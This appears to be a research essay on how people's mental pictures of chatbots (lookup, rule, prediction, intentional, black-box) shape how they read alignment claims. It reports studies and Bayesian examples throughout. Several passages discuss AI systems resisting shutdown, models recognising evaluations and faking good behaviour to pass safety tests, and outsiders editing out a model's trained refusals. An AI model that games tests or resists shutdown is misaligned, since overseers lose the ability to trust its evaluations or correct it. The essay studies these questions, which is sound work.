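The finding on age looks fragile. Older participants in Cheng's sample trusted AI more than younger ones did, but Schumann reports that in the Rutgers monitor trust was highest, at 60%, among people aged 18 to 24. Rutgers asked a different question, about confidence in AI to act in the public interest, but the difference in samples may matter more, because older people who take paid surveys on Prolific are probably unusually comfortable with computers.

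Trust can also change for reasons that seem unrelated to how people think AI works. Rutgers University reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence barely changed. The survey didn't establish the reason, but members of both parties more likely changed their minds about who was in charge of AI and whom it would benefit than about how it generates text.

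### The company and the services around the chatbot

People's ideas of what AI is also depend on where they encounter it. In *Welcome to the Brave New World*, workers defined AI in terms of efficiency and automation, while the general public associated it with many everyday technologies. Someone who hears "our AI is safe" at work might think of a machine that could replace them, but the same person might think of a smart speaker when they hear it at home.

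*Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people about chatbots that connect to other services. It compares "first-party" ecosystems such as Google Gemini's, where the company that makes the chatbot also owns the connected services, with "third-party" ones such as ChatGPT's, where outside companies supply them. The researchers identified four mental models, which differed in the role people gave the chatbot within the system. Participants had simpler and more consistent models of the third-party ecosystems, which they also trusted more and worried about less.

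Wang and colleagues say that the simpler mental model led to higher trust. Twenty-one interviews can't establish that, and the trust may have come from people's opinions of Google and OpenAI. The possibility is still interesting because the effect wouldn't depend on whether the mental model was correct. A simple mental model leaves out many places personal data might go, and people can't worry about a transfer they haven't imagined. None of this tests whether people accept a claim that a chatbot will behave as intended, but it suggests asking them about more than the language model.

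### Lin's six misconceptions

Pollsters decide which mistakes to offer as answers. Lin starts from the other end, by asking which mistakes people make when they argue about language models, and distinguishes six:

- Language models are "just autocomplete".
- They give "the average of the internet". A model learns a wide range of possible continuations, including rare ones. Bland answers usually reflect how a company has set up its product.
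- They only repeat memorised text. Most of their output in fact recombines patterns from many sources.
- They remember everything about a user, or nothing. People who say either are mixing up the model's fixed weights, the text of the current conversation, and the records that a company keeps separately.
- Alignment training is a removable filter on a neutral core.
- They think as humans do, or understand nothing at all. Lin thinks that both sides confuse being good at tasks with being an agent.

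Of the six ideas, only the removable filter is directly about alignment. People who hold it imagine that a company first builds a neutral, knowledgeable machine and then adds politeness, refusals or censorship. They think that removing these additions would leave the original machine intact.

Alignment training changes the model's weights, so there is no separate layer to remove. Lin adds that the model was never neutral, even before alignment training, because the text used in the first stage of training has its own norms, gaps and biases. Lin accepts that the misconception contains some truth, since companies do put separate filters around their models and can add or remove them without retraining. The mistake is to assume that alignment training works the same way.

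DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, is censored both by external filters and through its training. In DeepSeek's official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the status of Taiwan. Running the model on another computer avoids these filters, but some censorship remains because DeepSeek also trained the model under state-imposed constraints. When a question mixes a sensitive topic with a harmless one, the model may stop reasoning step by step once it reaches the sensitive part.

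Some outside groups have since trained the model further on factual answers to the questions it had refused, and others have edited or removed the parameters most closely associated with censorship. They reported far fewer refusals with little loss of ability elsewhere. Lin concludes that the censorship was "a substantial but partly editable component" of what the model had learned.

That conclusion supports the folk theory more than Lin's heading for it does. If outsiders can remove most of a model's political refusals and leave its mathematical ability largely intact, then people who think of alignment as removable are right about something important. But they are wrong to picture a "filter" over a "neutral core". Changing DeepSeek-R1 took more training or direct edits to its weights, and the result was a differently trained model rather than an original that had been there underneath.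 This distinction matters when a lab describes its safeguards. "We trained the model to refuse" and "we block such requests" describe separate safeguards that can fail separately, but a person who pictures one filter will hear them as the same promise. Lin notes that when a model's weights are secret, outsiders can't tell how much each safeguard contributes.

Lin calls the removable-filter view common, but the article is an expert's diagnosis of errors in public and scientific debate and doesn't count how many people hold the view. Lin looked for examples of six misconceptions in publishers' AI policies and found them for every one except this. Searchlight's questions on how AI learns and answers didn't include it as an option. The view may be widespread among people who swap tricks for getting around a chatbot's refusals and almost unknown among people who have never seen a refusal.

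### One picture or several?

The public's views of chatbots look quite different depending on how researchers ask about them. The table sorts the answers to Searchlight's two questions, along with the closest of Cheng's metaphors, into the five pictures. The fit is rough, and some popular metaphors, such as a tool or a brain, don't clearly belong to any of the five.

| Picture | Searchlight: what AI does when it answers | Searchlight: how AI learns to write | Cheng and colleagues: nearest metaphors |
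|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Database, 45% | People typed in answers, 23% | Search engine, 9%; library, 5% |
| Rule | Script, 21% | Programmers' rules, 33% | None |
| Prediction | Guessing the next words, 28% | Reading huge amounts of text, 39% | Mirror, 4%; synthesizer, 3% |
| Intentional | No such option | No such option | Assistant, 8%; child, 4%; teacher, 3%; friend, 2% |
| Black-box | No such option | No such option | Genie, 4%; unexplored realm, 2% |

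When Searchlight had people choose from a list, the idea that chatbots look up answers was by far the most common choice, at 45%, but only about 14% of people in Cheng's study came up with a search engine or a library by themselves. Cheng's data are older, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, since search-engine metaphors were becoming rarer during the study. It's more likely that Searchlight's list suggested the answer, as forced-choice questions often do. The list also didn't include the answers that a chatbot tries to please its users or that its makers don't understand it, so nobody could choose them.

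Even answer options that look clear can fit two mental models. A "script of prewritten responses" can be seen as a set of rules written by programmers or as a store of answers. Grouping the script with the database gives a figure of 66% of Americans who think chatbots retrieve stored text. Counting it as a rule gives a figure of 21% who think chatbots follow rules, or 33% using the question about learning.

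In Searchlight's survey, 39% of respondents chose reading as the way AI learns, but only 28% chose prediction as the way it answers. At least 11% must therefore have combined reading with something other than prediction. These answers can be consistent, since a person may imagine that AI read a great many books, stored them all, and now looks things up in them. That theory is sensible, but neither question could record all of it.

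Some metaphors also combine different ideas of what AI is. One participant wrote that it was as if Google had pretended to be human and spat back the top answers, which Cheng and colleagues categorized as "search engine". They categorized another answer, "a librarian that can recite information about every book on the shelves", as "library", although it also compares AI to a person. Several people compared AI to a dog that learns tricks for rewards. These answers were labeled "animal", but they describe training with human ratings better than most answers in the other categories do.

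Researchers could learn more from a prediction test like the one Popowski and colleagues used for feeds. Someone who believes that a chatbot looks up stored answers should expect the same question to get the same answer twice. O'Brien and colleagues mention a study of students who seem to have expected this, since they were alarmed when a repeated prompt produced a different program. A person who ticks "database" on a survey but isn't surprised when the wording changes may have no firm picture of a database, or may rely on a second picture during conversation. Such a person could also act like the user one of the co-authors described, who was told by a chatbot that a task would take several weeks and came back weeks later to ask how it was going.

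## Do people think AI systems have intentions, and what changes that belief?

Searchlight's survey did not offer the view that AI systems have intentions as an answer. Psychologists ask about it more directly in studies of mind perception, the extent to which people attribute mental capacities such as planning or feeling to something. In these studies, people attribute a fair amount of thinking to chatbots and very little feeling. Whether they also attribute intentions to chatbots depends a lot on how the question is worded.

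### Measuring a perceived mind

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, two at a time. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Most of the surveys covered one mental capacity each, and together they covered 18. For example, a respondent might judge whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more able to feel pain, and then do the same for the other 77 pairs.

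The researchers averaged the answers for each character and checked which capacities went together. Characters that seemed capable of fear usually seemed capable of hunger too, so a single score can summarise both. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such scores, reduced the 18 capacities to two dimensions. *Experience* covered 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, desire and consciousness. *Agency* covered the other seven, including self-control, memory, planning and thought. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the averaged answers, and Agency for another 8%.

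Respondents rated some characters very differently on the two dimensions, even though Agency looks minor in those figures. They gave God, for example, a great deal of Agency and little Experience. The dimensions also correlated with different moral judgments. People thought that characters high in Agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (*r* = 0.82, against 0.22 for Experience), and they were more reluctant to harm characters high in Experience (*r* = 0.85, against 0.26 for Agency).

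Planning and desire fell on different dimensions. This matters for alignment claims because the AI in a typical safety argument makes plans and pursues a goal but doesn't need to feel anything. A survey about whether AI is conscious therefore measures belief in a capacity that most safety arguments don't depend on.

### How much mind do people see in AI?

Consciousness has nevertheless received most of the publicity. In July 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reported that 67% saw some possibility that it was conscious. The University of Waterloo quoted Colombatto as saying that for most of the public, "AI consciousness is already a reality".

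That is a strong reading of the result, because the 67% included everyone who chose any rating above the minimum. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans the same question about ChatGPT in the summer of 2024, and 57% chose a rating above the minimum. The median rating was 6 out of 100, but a minority gave much higher ratings, which raised the mean to 21.5.

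Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* by asking for probabilities. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view. The median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had it was 5% among the public and 1% among researchers. For the chance that one would have it by 2100, the medians were 60% and 70%. The public's median estimate of the chance that this would never happen was 25%, compared with 10% among researchers.

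The two groups disagreed more about what an AI could do without subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the list that a majority of the researchers thought required it. Many safety arguments involve an extremely capable machine that perhaps feels nothing. Someone who shares the public's view may find such a machine hard to imagine, though Dreksler and colleagues did not test this. They did find that 59% of the public and 46% of the researchers thought AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without.

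Ratings of separate capacities give a clearer idea of what people have in mind. Colombatto and colleagues had their participants rate ChatGPT on 20 capacities, again from 1 to 100. The ten related to intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and deciding, averaged 59, and the ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness, averaged 12. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, asked about 40 capacities on a scale from 1 to 7. Their factor analysis produced three groups, which they called cognitive (average 4.60), emotional (1.75) and physiological (1.12). The two scales are easier to compare if each average is expressed as a share of the available range:

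(rating − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

Intelligence then comes to 59% and experience to 11% in Colombatto's study. In Chen's, cognitive capacities come to 60% and emotional capacities to 12.5%. The studies used different lists of capacities, so the close match between their figures is partly luck, but both found a large gap between thinking and feeling.

Intentions fall between the two. Colombatto and colleagues counted planning as part of intelligence, which got high ratings. In Chen's data, "having intentions" belonged to the emotional group, along with having free will, holding beliefs and being self-aware. Those four and "having thoughts" averaged 2.14 out of 7 in November 2024, or 19% of the range. If the samples are comparable, many people accept that a chatbot can plan but hesitate to say that it intends anything. A survey could therefore find that belief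 in AI intentions is common or rare depending on whether it asked about "planning" or "having intentions".

### Why people anthropomorphise

Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute human characteristics, intentions or emotions to things that aren't human. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, set out to explain why people do this in some situations and not in others. They proposed three influences:

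- *Elicited agent knowledge* is what people know about humans, which they apply to something else when it comes readily to mind and seems to fit.
- *Effectance motivation* is the wish to understand and predict what something will do. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a framework for research on robots, explains that people should anthropomorphise more when uncertainty about the thing makes them anxious and when predicting it matters to them.
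- *Sociality motivation* is the desire for company, which should make people who lack human connection more likely to find it elsewhere.

A chatbot could trigger all three, since it writes fluently in the first person, is hard to predict in detail and is always available. The content of its replies also matters. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which people judged a model's consciousness more by the self-reflection and emotional expression in its text than by how much it seemed to know. But the same cue made a model seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others.

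Colombatto and colleagues found that participants who often used social AI apps such as Replika gave ChatGPT higher consciousness ratings, which would fit an explanation based on the desire for company. Use of ordinary chatbots had no detectable relationship with the ratings in this sample, although in the 2023 survey people who used ChatGPT more had rated it as more conscious. The finding about social apps may instead arise because people who already think a machine can have feelings are more likely to download an AI companion.

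People can also respond to a chatbot socially without believing that it has a mind. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor they measured of a student using it more the following week. The researchers connect this to earlier research arguing that people apply social rules to computers without deciding to. But an apology often comes with another attempt at the task, so students may have come back for the new attempt rather than the apology.

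### When a chatbot produces nonsense

If people anthropomorphise to explain what they can't predict, a chatbot should seem more like it has a mind when it suddenly produces gibberish than when it works normally. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people interact with ChatGPT 3.5, which gave them meaningless, unpredictable replies, and interviewed them about it. Participants who had a background in computer science or regularly used language models thought the nonsense was an error, while novices thought the model was producing it of its own accord.

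The nonsense also abruptly changed how participants saw ChatGPT, from a soothing, polite presence to an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind. In Ammari's reading of the study, experienced users could go back to thinking of ChatGPT as a machine and carry on, while novices had no mental model that could explain what had happened.

This is the clearest sign in these studies that people's existing picture of AI affects how they interpret a machine's behaviour. Two people could read the same news report about an AI misbehaving, and one might conclude that its makers had been careless, the other that it had a will of its own. But 20 interviews can't show how common either reaction is. ChatGPT 3.5 is also several generations out of date, so beginners today may rarely see a completely nonsensical reply.

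It is also unclear what the experienced users had that the novices lacked. Technical knowledge is the obvious explanation for the computer scientists, but it is less convincing for the other experienced users, because regular users in Searchlight's survey were barely better than anyone else at saying how AI produces its answers. The other experienced users may just have seen chatbots fail before.

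### Machines, tools or companions

Chen and colleagues tested whether a short message can change how much of a mind people think a language model has. They made three videos, all under five minutes long, each based on one of Dennett's stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with agency and intentions. All three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how the models learn from data.

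In Study 1, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge watched one of the videos or none, then rated the 40 capacities. People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for physiological ones. The machine and tool videos had no detectable effect on ratings. Perhaps those videos matched what people already assumed, since people who watched no video averaged 2.44.

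The companion video mentioned five of the 40 capacities. The difference remained when the researchers left those out, so participants were doing more than repeating what they had just heard. They may still have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, because they gave their ratings straight after the video. The effect was also small, at 0.36 points on a 1-to-7 scale, and ratings of emotional capacities stayed near the bottom. The average doesn't show whether many people changed their minds slightly or a few changed theirs a lot.

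Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings (4.95 out of 7, against 4.47 for those who watched none), but viewers overall rated language models about the same as non-viewers did. Confidence seems easier to change than belief, as it did with daily use in the Rutgers survey.

### Does seeing a mind lead to trust?

In Study 1, stated trust in the output of language models was lowest after the companion video (4.31 out of 7) and highest after the tool video (4.77).

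Nine months later, in August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a measure of reliance. Participants answered eight obscure factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half, including some of the correct ones, contradicted themselves. For example, one answer confirmed that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving in the area.

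The companion video again raised people's ratings of mental capacities, and there was no evidence that its effect had changed. The video did not make people rely on Theta more. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen.

The machine video did make people less likely to agree with Theta when it contradicted itself. People who had watched it agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% among all participants. In the study's regression, a contradiction multiplied the odds of agreement by about 0.35 for people who saw no video (*e*^−1.054) and by about 0.19 for people who saw the machine video (*e*^(−1.054 − 0.587)). Half of the contradictory answers were correct, so rejecting more of them showed caution but not necessarily better judgement.

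The machine video therefore changed what people did with a bad answer without changing their ratings of the AI's mind, so lower mind perception can't easily explain the effect. It seems more likely that hearing how a model generates text reminded people that fluent text can be wrong.

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether attributing mind to ChatGPT is linked to relying on its advice. Their 410 participants decided 40 times which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing one attributed to ChatGPT. This advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, and it was right only 62% of the time. When it conflicted with their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence switched more often, and those who rated it higher on experience switched slightly less often.

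This might explain why the companion video didn't increase trust. The video raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by the same 0.53 points, and if the two have opposite effects on trust, they could cancel out. However, Chen asked people what they felt, whereas Colombatto's result is about what people did, and the two diverged in Colombatto's study. Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (*r* = 0.25), but if anything they took its advice less (*r* = −0.10). Both studies also used trivia questions, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion may matter more when the advice is about relationships or mental health.

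### Do people mean it?

Someone who rates a chatbot 5 out of 7 for "having intentions" may literally believe it has them, may be speaking figuratively, or may be using the idea to predict what it will write next. The same is true of someone who says ChatGPT "wants" to please.

Theriault and Young (2014) point out that someone may credit a car or a clock with "a mind of its own" and still know that real mental states may require something like a brain. People seem to do the same with AI. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users consistently attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems had none.

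The practical case for such talk is strong. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, we can predict what ChatGPT will write well by thinking of it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant with matching beliefs and goals. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that such predictions work so well for humans because beliefs and desires really exist, and the same argument might extend to language models. But while successful predictions are a reason to keep using a theory, they are much weaker evidence that it is true. The valve theory of thermostats, for example, is wrong even though it gives good predictions in many houses.

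A rating scale can't distinguish people who literally believe an AI has intentions from people who are using a figure of speech. Researchers might be able to tell them apart by offering a choice between "it wants to please me" and "its training makes agreeable answers more likely". Someone who was only using a figure of speech should be happy to switch to the second.

Researchers could also ask about blame, which correlated with perceived Agency in Gray's study. When Shi and colleagues asked 34 people who was responsible for a chatbot's manipulative replies, some said the model, while others said the company or the user. But blaming the model doesn't necessarily mean believing it has intentions, since people also blame the brakes for a car crash.

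A better test would be to ask people to predict what an AI would do in unfamiliar situations. Someone who talks about a chatbot's intentions only to get through a conversation has no reason to expect it to do anything afterward, but someone who believes it really wants to please people should expect it to pursue that goal elsewhere, for instance when it controls an email account or when its makers are about to replace it. These predictions would also be more relevant to safety arguments than a consciousness rating, because accepting those arguments means believing that an AI will keep pursuing a goal in situations nobody has yet observed.

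## What does each picture of AI imply about an alignment claim?

Someone who thinks of AI as a set of written rules and someone who thinks of it as a mind would understand each of the following statements differently if they read it in the news. A scientist warns that "advanced AI may resist being turned off". A research team says of a chatbot's odd behaviour, "we found the internal feature that causes this". A company announces that "our model passed its safety tests".

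This section is analysis, and the table gives predictions of how a person would understand each claim if they reasoned consistently from a single picture of AI. Later sections compare some of these predictions with experiments.

| Picture | "AI may resist being turned off" | "We found the internal feature" | "Our model passed its safety tests" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Somebody programmed it to resist | Engineers found the line of code | The program works as written, and will work the same way after release |
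| Lookup | Makes little sense, since a database only answers questions | Engineers found the stored entry | The answers that testers looked up were fine |
| Prediction | It may write what a resisting AI would write | Researchers found a learned pattern that makes some words likelier | It wrote acceptable text in reply to the test prompts |
| Intentional | It wants to stay on, or needs to in order to get something else | Researchers found a thought or a motive | It behaved well while people were watching |
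| Black-box | Nobody can rule it out | Hard to believe, since nobody can explain AI | It gave good answers for reasons nobody knows |

### The warning about shutdown

Someone who pictures AI as a set of written rules would hear a warning that an AI might resist shutdown as a claim about its programmers. They would reject the warning unless they could think of a person with a reason to write a rule telling the AI to resist, and they would expect deleting that rule to fix the problem. No programmer wrote the weights of a language model, so the absence of such a rule is little evidence that the model won't resist, though the reasoning would be sensible for a system made of written rules.

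People who picture AI as a lookup system would probably dismiss the warning. That would be correct for an actual database, but they would be overlooking chatbots that work through a task in a loop.

Someone with the prediction picture can accept that a model trained on a lot of science fiction might write a convincing refusal to be switched off, and still think the refusal is harmless. That is true if the words only appear on a screen, but if software runs the model's output as commands, a predicted command has the same effect as an intended one. Lin similarly argues that, in policy debates, people who treat language models as mere parrots understate the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse.

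The intentional picture makes the warning easy to understand, but whether people believe it also depends on which intentions they attribute to the AI. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as kind and eager to please might expect it to agree to be turned off. Others might accept the warning because they imagine the AI fears death, although the safety argument doesn't depend on the AI having feelings.

People with the black-box picture have reason to accept that AI *may* resist shutdown, but not to conclude that it will. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) takes a fairly similar position, describing loss of control as a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". But ignorance alone doesn't make resistance to shutdown more likely than other strange behaviour, so a person needs some further argument to take this warning more seriously than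 warnings about other behaviour.

### The claim about an internal feature

People with the rule or lookup picture would probably accept this claim too easily. They would imagine that the researchers had found a single line of code or stored answer and could now delete it to end the behaviour. Someone who thinks of alignment as a removable filter might expect that a safeguard could be found and deleted in the same way. A person with the intentional picture might think of the discovery as mind-reading. A person with the black-box picture has to either reject the claim or admit that researchers can explain some of what AI does.

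The prediction picture comes closest to what the researchers mean. Someone who holds it can usefully ask how the model's output changes when the researchers strengthen or weaken the feature.

The answer can be more complicated than the word "causes" suggests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked inside six models for a signal that distinguishes a test from an ordinary conversation. They compared each model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference as a signal to measure on new prompts. In every model, at the best layer, this signal separated test prompts from real users' messages better than chance. When they shifted the internal activity of some of the models towards the "test" side, the models' text showed more signs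 of test awareness.

In normal operation, however, the signal barely predicted which replies would show such signs. The correlation was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them it was no better than for a randomly chosen signal. The researchers could truthfully say they had found something inside the models that *can* cause the behaviour, but not that it explains any particular reply. A person who imagines a line of code would expect the first claim to imply the second.

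### The claim about safety tests

The claim about tests is the easiest to put into numbers. Call a system unsafe if it would misbehave in ordinary use. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system is safe, given that it passed:

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) / [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)].

Suppose a person starts out thinking that the system has a 50% chance of being safe, and that a safe system always passes. The formula then reduces to 1/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the chance that an unsafe system passes. People with different pictures of AI have reason to choose different values of *q*. The values here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

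Someone with the rule picture might set *q* at 5%, because a bad rule should show up when testers run the program. A pass raises their estimate to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5), or about 95%. Someone with the black-box picture, who has little idea what the tests would catch, might choose 40%, and a pass would raise their estimate to 71%. Someone with an intentional picture might suspect that an unsafe system would behave well because it knew about the test. If they choose 80%, a pass raises their estimate to only 56%.

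For someone with the lookup picture, *q* depends on how many questions the testers asked. If one stored answer in a thousand is dangerous and the testers ask 1,000 questions at random, they have a 37% chance of missing every dangerous answer (0.999^1000). With 3,000 questions, the chance falls to 5%. Someone with the prediction picture should care more about whether the test prompts resembled the ones people type.

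The suspicion behind the 80% figure has some basis. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. But a model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave better in one, and neither they nor Heidari and colleagues show that unsafe systems pass 80% of the time. A person can also share the suspicion without attributing intentions to a model, since they might think that prompts that look like tests lead it to predict the sort of text that passes tests.

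Now suppose outside experts run a harder test, disguised as ordinary use, which an unsafe system passes only 10% of the time regardless of how it did on the company's test. The chance that an unsafe system passes both tests is then 0.1 × *q*.

| Picture | Chance that an unsafe system passes the company's test | Estimate that the system is safe after it passes | Estimate after it also passes the outside test |
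|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 5% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Black-box | 40% | 71% | 96% |
| Intentional | 80% | 56% | 93% |

The gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from about 40 percentage points to about 7, but only if people believe the disguise works. A second test does little to change the estimate of anyone who expects it to fail in the same way as the first. For example, if someone with the intentional picture thinks that a system able to fool the company would also fool the outsiders 90% of the time, the second pass raises their estimate only from 56% to 58%.

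The pictures make much less difference when a system fails the company's test. If safe systems fail it 2% of the time by accident, a failure reduces the estimates to about 2%, 3% and 9%.

People's final estimates also don't show how they reasoned. A person with the rule picture who starts at 20% and a person with the intentional picture who starts at 80% both reach 83% after learning that the AI passed the test. To measure how much the result changed each person's estimate, researchers would have to ask for estimates before and after announcing it.

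### Moving apart on the same evidence

In these examples everyone becomes more confident after a pass, though by different amounts. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, explain how two reasonable people can move in opposite directions. They write Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

new odds = [P(evidence | safe) / P(evidence | unsafe)] × old odds.

A person becomes more confident that the system is safe if the ratio in brackets is above 1, and less confident if it is below 1. In their example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. The spectator who thinks Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the one who thinks Smith is playing black concludes the opposite.

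People who agree about how likely each result is under each hypothesis can't update in opposite directions like this, even if they start with different beliefs about which hypothesis is true. They can update in opposite directions if another factor also affects the result and they disagree about that factor. With AI, the factor could be whether the system can detect that it is being tested.

Suppose Ana and Tom both think there is a 50% chance that an AI system is safe. They agree that a safe system would pass a hard test only 70% of the time, because it makes honest mistakes. They also agree that an unsafe system would pass 5% of the time if it couldn't recognise the test and 95% if it could, because it would then fake flawless behaviour. Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that an unsafe system could recognise the test, so she expects it to pass 14% of the time (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05). Tom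 thinks the chance is 90%, so he expects it to pass 86% of the time. When the system passes, Ana's estimate that it is safe rises to 83% and Tom's falls to 45%.

Jern and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a 1991 study by Plous, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it was unsafe. Perhaps the supporters expected breakdowns and were reassured that the safeguards worked, while the opponents thought a safe plant wouldn't break down at all. Jern and colleagues stress that this explanation is only a possibility, because nobody measured what the participants assumed. A company that announces it caught and fixed a dangerous behaviour before release could divide the public in the same way.

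Their own experiment gives what they call "qualified support". They had 417 people diagnose a fictional patient from two contradictory test results. In one condition, a chart of how common each disease was gave participants good reason to become more certain of their first diagnosis. Among those who also had to say which result was more likely to be right, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition. In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 people and found a similar difference (45% against 31%). But the average change in certainty barely differed from the control condition's, and a model limited to two possibilities at a time matched people's answers better than ideal Bayesian reasoning did. People may therefore fail to draw the conclusions that their own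 picture of AI implies.

This kind of reasoning cannot excuse every change in belief. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, points out that people's beliefs often change in predictable ways, which standard Bayesian theory forbids. In the worked example, the person with the intentional picture expects a pass 90% of the time. A pass would raise their estimate to 56% and a failure would reduce it to zero. The average of those two estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, is the 50% they started with. Tom can reasonably treat a pass as a bad sign only if he would treat a failure as a good one. If either result would make him more suspicious, he is like the gambler Jern and colleagues describe, who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whichever colour comes up.

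### Other reasons people might believe or doubt a claim

The same person can hold several pictures of AI, so predictions based on a single picture may fail. *Seeing Minds in Others* notes that people tend to explain a machine's behavior by its intentions when they have no better explanation, so the black-box picture could easily turn into the intentional one. The wording of a claim might also affect which picture comes to mind, since "resist" suggests a will and "passed its tests" suggests a product. Mixed pictures would be hard to detect from people's estimates. Someone who gives equal weight to the rule and intentional pictures would set *q* at 42.5% and reach 70% after a pass, almost the same as someone with the black-box picture.

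A more serious objection is that people may form an attitude to AI first and then choose a picture to fit it. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, show how strongly attitudes can affect the way people read evidence. They ran two experiments in Germany, with 1,692 and 2,464 participants. In one task, some participants saw a table of invented safety tests. Conventional cars had 223 drives without a dangerous incident and 75 with one, while self-driving cars had 107 without and 21 with. The self-driving cars did better, with incidents on 16% of drives against 25%, but participants had to compare the proportions to see it. Other participants saw the numbers reversed, or saw the cars labelled only A and B.

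Participants' attitudes to AI made no difference to how well they read the table when it had neutral labels. With the real labels, they did better when the right answer suited their attitudes and worse when it didn't. In a similar task about parking permits, the effect was about 20 percentage points in each direction. People in the worked example disagreed about what a pass meant, but these participants disagreed about what the numbers were. Explaining that disagreement doesn't require a picture of how AI works. But the experiments didn't measure such pictures, so they don't show that attitudes produce them.

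Baker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, found that people who reported more mental conflict after watching a video of a robot thought it had more of a mind. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* mentions an earlier study in which people saw more mind in robots that somebody had harmed. If feelings can change how much mind people see in a robot, worrying about AI might sometimes lead them to the intentional picture.

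Finally, people may care more about who is speaking than about how chatbots work. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive, although the message was about politics, not how chatbots work. The conversations were about economics, so the effect could differ for claims about AI safety.

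Opinions of AI companies have also begun to divide by party. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly in both 2024 and 2026, but the figure fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. This divide may be fairly new, since *How new issues become polarized* found broad support for early AI policy among legislators of both parties and says the issue did not yet have established partisan cues.

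Bayes' rule can also account for distrust. Suppose people think there is a 30% chance the company would announce a pass regardless of the test result. For someone with the rule picture, the chance that an unsafe system would be announced as passing rises from 5% to 33.5% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05), so the announcement raises their confidence that the system is safe to 75% instead of 95%. For someone with the intentional picture, confidence rises to 54% instead of 56%. The gap between them falls from 40 points to 21, so people's pictures of AI should matter most when they trust the company.

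### Results that would count against the predictions

Each picture leads to at least one prediction that an experiment could contradict:

- People with the rule picture should find the shutdown warning more believable if the story includes a careless or malicious programmer. The prediction fails if this makes no more difference to them than to anyone else.
- People with the lookup picture should be especially reassured by a larger number of test questions. It would count against this if they were no more sensitive to the number than other people.
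- With the prediction picture, a person should worry more about an AI that can run commands than about one that can only write text. If they rate the shutdown warning as equally likely for both, they aren't reasoning as predicted.
- People who think that an AI might put on a good show should get much more reassurance from a disguised test than from an announced one. Equal reassurance from both would contradict this.
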